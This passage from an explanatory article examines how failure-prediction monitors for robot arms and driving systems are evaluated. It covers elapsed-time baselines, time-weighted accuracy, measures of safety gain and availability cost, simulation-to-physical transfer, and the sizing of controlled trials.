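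The lengths of the attempts alone determine how well such a clock can do. Let S be the share of successful attempts that have ended by a given step, and F the share of failed attempts that have ended by then. A clock that raises its alarm at that step catches every failure still in progress, a share of 1 − F. It raises no alarm in the successes that have already ended, a share of S. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two shares, is

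½ × [(1 − F) + S] = ½ × [1 + (S − F)]

The best step for the alarm is where S − F is largest. If that largest gap is D, no clock can have a balanced accuracy above (1 + D)/2.

For example, suppose the limit is 100 steps and all failed attempts reach it, while 90% of successful ones end by step 60. D is then 0.9. A timer that raises an alarm at step 60 in any attempt still running catches every failure and raises a false alarm in 10% of successes, so its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. Most published monitors for robot arms have a lower balanced accuracy.

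For example, when a real robot pushed a chair in the Sentinel experiments, every successful attempt ended by step 24 and every failed one lasted at least 40 steps. An alarm based on elapsed time, calibrated on ten other successes, went off at step 24. It caught all ten failures and raised two false alarms. A monitor based on GPT-4o caught nine failures with no false alarms. That is a better result, but with only 20 attempts the difference could easily be chance.

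Li and colleagues also reran FIPER, the monitor that checks for both unfamiliar views and scattered plans, on its five published tasks. The last column covers only attempts still in progress after a quarter of the time limit, where any predictor based only on elapsed time scores 0.5.

| Task | Balanced accuracy, FIPER | Balanced accuracy, clock | Time-weighted accuracy, FIPER | Time-weighted accuracy, clock | FIPER, attempts in progress at one quarter |
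| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.542 | 0.511 | 0.547 |
| Stacking | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| PushT | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.554 | 0.525 | 0.533 |
| Pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.676 | 0.498 | 0.669 |
| PushChair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.833 | – |

FIPER and the clock differ most on PushT, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. All the failed attempts ran to the limit of 38 steps. FIPER caught 98% of failures and the clock caught 100%, but FIPER raised a false alarm in 56% of successful attempts, compared with 6% for the clock. On Stacking, the clock never raised an alarm because its threshold, set from the lengths of earlier successes, was too high. A better threshold would have given it a score of up to 0.992.

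The problem is common in published data. The researchers calculated the ceiling for 25 sets of recorded attempts released with FIPER, Sentinel and SAFE, and it was at least 0.76 in 21 of them. Fourteen of the 25 sets are versions of PushT, so this is weaker evidence than 25 separate datasets would be. In the four exceptions, successful attempts mostly ran to the time limit as well. A high ceiling means that time alone could have produced a high score, but it does not prove that a monitor is only measuring time.

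Li and colleagues then tested the effect of the stopping rule alone. They recorded 816 new simulated attempts by GR00T N1.7, a robot policy from Nvidia, and let every attempt run to the time limit even after a success. On these recordings, the clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500. When they cut each successful recording at the moment of success and changed nothing else, it rose to 0.965 (95% confidence interval 0.946 to 0.981). The researchers acknowledge that the design almost guarantees this result, but the experiment did show that the successes came early enough for the rule to matter.

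### What the clock does not explain

A monitor may reasonably use elapsed time, since a robot that has spent three times as long as usual on a task is probably in trouble. But a timer needs almost no hardware or computation, so a monitor with a camera and a neural network should predict failures better than a timer does.

The clock's main weakness is that it warns late, and time-weighted accuracy takes this into account. A failed attempt earns a credit of

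1 − (step of the first alarm / time limit)

or zero if no alarm sounds. The measure is the average of this credit over failed attempts and the share of successful attempts without an alarm, with equal weight. In the example with D = 0.9, the clock sounds at step 60 of 100, so each failure earns 0.4 and the time-weighted accuracy is (0.4 + 0.9)/2 = 0.65. Compare a monitor that catches 80% of failures at step 20 and raises a false alarm in 20% of successes. Its balanced accuracy is only 0.80, but its time-weighted accuracy is (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.8)/2 = 0.72.

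On FIPER's five tasks, the clock's time-weighted accuracy was never significantly higher than FIPER's, and it was clearly lower on Stacking and Pretzel. Time-weighted accuracy does not fully prevent a clock from scoring well, because a clock with the best possible alarm step would have beaten FIPER on Stacking (0.646 to 0.617) and PushT (0.570 to 0.554). However, nobody could choose that step without knowing the test results. FIPER's figures also benefited from the test data, because its developers chose the window length and threshold type by their results on the test attempts. When Li and colleagues made that choice on half of the attempts and scored FIPER on the other half, its time-weighted accuracy fell by 0.04 on average.

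Comparing only attempts that are still in progress at the same step also removes the clock's advantage. At a quarter of the time limit, FIPER was better than chance on Sorting and Stacking, but not clearly better on PushT. With GR00T, a simple score of how unusual the camera images looked had an AUROC of 0.73 at one quarter, 0.76 at one half and 0.68 at three quarters. The images therefore contained information beyond elapsed time, although only 42 successful attempts were still in progress at three quarters.

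For each task, SAFE cut every attempt to the length of the shortest one, so elapsed time alone could not separate failed attempts from successful ones at the same task. But failure rates still differed between tasks, and in SAFE's simulated dataset of ten tasks, a predictor that knew only which task the robot was attempting had an AUROC of 0.843. Part of a monitor's combined score can come from recognising hard tasks, so researchers need to publish results for each task as well.

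### Three levels of claim

A monitor that predicts failures better than a clock may still be useless in practice. Li and colleagues separate three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Test | Result in *EgoOddball* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vision adds to the prediction | Compare predictors with and without the camera on the same attempts in progress | A very small gain |
| The monitor relies on relevant parts of the image | Change the monitor's images while the robot's movements stay the same | Small exploratory checks |
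| Acting on the alarm is beneficial | Run a controlled experiment that measures outcomes and costs | Not tested |

For the first claim, the comparison predictor already used the task, the elapsed time, and the robot's position and past actions. In 1,248 new simulated attempts, adding the camera score raised the AUROC by 0.0035 (95% confidence interval 0.0007 to 0.0062). The researchers had decided beforehand that a gain below 0.02 would be too small to matter in practice. An earlier test with 416 attempts was inconclusive because, for one task, only four of the attempts still in progress went on to succeed, and the plan required five.

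Cameras may still be useful for monitoring. The comparison predictor already had some visual information, because the robot's policy uses the camera to choose its actions. The camera score was also very simple.

The second claim is easy to confuse with sensitivity to the image. In recordings of the chair task, Li and colleagues covered a quarter of every image with a black square. The average novelty score rose from 0.03 to 0.43, but the score's AUROC for predicting failure fell from 0.94 to 0.33, so it no longer distinguished failures from successes. A fairer test covers the object the robot has to pick up and compares the effect with that of covering an equally large patch elsewhere. In a trial, covering the object changed the score by an average of 0.039, compared with 0.008 for the other patch.

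To claim that a warning was early, researchers also need to know when the failure began, and the time the attempt ended is a poor substitute. Suppose reviewers of a video agree that a mug started to slip between 12.0 and 12.6 seconds. If the robot needs 2 seconds to respond, the alarm has to arrive by 10.0 seconds, in case the slip started at 12.0. If the monitor takes 0.3 seconds to process an image, it has to use one from 9.7 seconds or earlier. If it predicts failures only within the next 3 seconds, the image also has to come from 9.6 seconds or later, in case the slip started at 12.6. Only images from between 9.6 and 9.7 seconds are therefore certain to be both early enough for the robot to respond and within 3 seconds of the slip.

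### Safety gained and availability lost

Recall and precision treat every failure as equally serious and leave out what the system does after an alarm. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed to score the whole system instead. They assign each situation one value for safety and another for progress with the mission, and add up each value over what follows. They then calculate three averages:

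- Safety gain is the safety with the monitor minus the safety without it.
- Residual hazard is the safety with a perfect model minus the safety with the monitor.
- Availability cost is the mission progress without the monitor minus the progress with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor.

The hypothetical predictor from the first section covered 1,000 windows, caught 40 of 50 failures and raised 95 false alarms. If every correct alarm prevents its failure and every false alarm wastes one window of driving, the safety gain is 40/1,000 = 0.04, the residual hazard is 10/1,000 = 0.01 and the availability cost is 95/1,000 = 0.095.

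Now suppose the response works only half the time, and two of the 95 unnecessary stops cause a crash. The monitor prevents 20 failures and causes 2, so the safety gain falls to 0.018 and the residual hazard rises to 0.032, although recall and precision have not changed. With a worse response, the safety gain could be negative, meaning the system would be safer without the monitor.

Nobody can calculate everything that might follow from one prediction, so Guerin and colleagues estimate the values on a labelled dataset. The estimates depend on assumptions, such as whether all errors are equally dangerous, and the researchers argue that most studies of monitors do not check their own assumptions. They also warn that a result applies only to the tested model and its conditions of use. The main advantage of the method is probably that developers have to write these assumptions down.

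Dario and colleagues later applied the three measures to the network that locates runways, which made an error on about 20% of images. Three kinds of monitor together rejected about half of the images with an error, at an availability cost of about 0.3. Out of every 100 images, the aircraft would therefore lose about 30 good ones to avoid 10 bad ones. These figures are per image, so they do not show how many approaches the monitors would have made safer. *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs* (2024) applies the same measures to monitors for language models, alongside AUROC and computing time.

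### From simulation to a physical car

Most of the driving results come from simulators, where researchers can cause hundreds of crashes safely. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested how well such results carry over to a physical vehicle. They used a 1:16 scale electric car on an 11-metre indoor track and recreated both in a simulator. They matched the camera, frame rate and speed, then trained three steering networks (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch) separately for each environment.

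In normal conditions, each network drove 50 laps without leaving the track in either environment. The distributions of steering angles were statistically indistinguishable between the two environments, but the distributions of paths differed. The physical car turned more sharply and corrected its course more often than the simulated one. Noise in the camera images and the delay between a command and the wheels' response may both have contributed. From the steering angles alone, the simulator would have seemed accurate enough.

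The paths may differ partly because the car's position was measured differently. The simulator recorded the exact position, whereas on the physical track, which was 52 centimetres wide, another network estimated it from camera images with an average error of 2.3 centimetres.

The researchers then altered the camera images as the car drove, using 19 effects such as blur, noise and artificial snow, each at five strengths. With three networks, this gave 285 settings, and the car drove one lap in each environment for every setting.

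| Result of the lap | Simulator | Physical car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stayed on the track | 88 | 79 |
| Left the track and recovered | 45 | 15 |
| Left the track for good | 152 | 191 |

The number of laps with a failure was similar, at 197 and 206, but the failures on the physical track were more serious. The severity score, which also depends on how early the car left the track, was the same in both environments for 58% of settings. The physical car did worse in 27% and better in 15%. Attacks with specially calculated image patterns, by contrast, did more harm in the simulator in 16 of 36 settings and never did more harm on the physical track.

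Uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout, the most relevant measurement for failure predictors, was higher on the physical car than in the simulator. The difference was negligible for DAVE-2, small for Chauffeur and large for Epoch. A threshold fitted in the simulator would therefore probably raise more false alarms on a physical car, at least with Epoch.

The ranking of situations by uncertainty carried over from the simulator to the physical car better than the uncertainty values did. Of 86 settings in which the simulated car completed its lap, 25 led to a failure on the physical track. The researchers selected the settings in which the network's uncertainty in the simulator was above the median, and these included 21 of the 25 failures and 21 settings in which the physical car succeeded. Uncertainty in a simulator can therefore help developers decide what to test physically, although this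 method predicts failure over a whole lap and doesn't give a warning a few seconds before it happens.

The study probably understates the gap for a car on a public road. The track had no traffic, the car travelled at about 3 miles per hour, and software added the snow to the images in both environments. Real snow also changes tyre grip and can cover the lens. MazraehKhatiri rebuilt recorded drone flights in a simulator mainly to narrow this gap.

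### A trial that could show prevented failures

To find out whether a monitor prevents failures, researchers need to run the same system with and without it. For example, they could randomly choose before each drive whether a car responds to alarms or only records them (shadow mode). The driving software, monitor and alarm threshold must stay the same throughout the trial, and both groups of drives must have the same mix of routes and weather.

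Here is an invented result for a predictor with a recall of 80%.

| Crashes per 1,000 drives | Alarms only recorded | Car responds to alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the original hazards | 50 | 22 |
| From the response itself | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 50 | 31 |

The predictor warns of 40 of the 50 crashes. In 12 cases the warning comes too late, so the response prevents 28. It also causes 9 new crashes, for example when the car brakes for no reason and another vehicle hits it from behind. The net reduction is 19 crashes, or 38%, which is less than half the predictor's recall of 80%. The total number of crashes matters most, because investigators may disagree about what caused a particular crash. The trial should also count unfinished trips, late arrivals and requests for a person to take over.

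A third group of runs would help separate the value of the predictor from the value of caution. A car that often slows down will probably crash less, whatever triggers the slowing. Li and colleagues suggest comparing responses triggered by the predictor with responses triggered by a clock or a simple rule about the system's state. If both groups slow down equally often and have the same number of crashes, the predictor has added nothing. They also recommend that researchers include every run they assigned to a group, because leaving out drives that ended early would remove many of the cases in which the response did harm.

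A simulator allows an even closer comparison. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the complete state of a simulated robot arm and its policy at regular points, then restarted from the same state with different responses, for a total of 128,340 continuations. This method can show whether acting on a particular alarm would have helped and when the robot could last have recovered. Zhou and colleagues also counted the hazards that responses caused in their insulin-pump simulations.

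Trials on the road would have to be much larger. Suppose the monitor halves the crash rate from λ to λ/2, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. Each group then needs a distance of roughly

7.84 × (λ + λ/2) / (λ/2)² = 47 / λ

For a car that fails once in 1,000 hours, the same formula gives 47,000 hours per group, or 47 days for 100 cars that each drive ten hours a day. Serious injuries are far rarer. At the human benchmark of 0.15 serious crashes per million miles in Los Angeles, each group would need about 314 million miles, more than the 271.3 million that Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. A trial of practical size would have to count milder events, such as lane departures and emergency braking, and researchers would still need evidence that fewer of these events mean fewer injuries.
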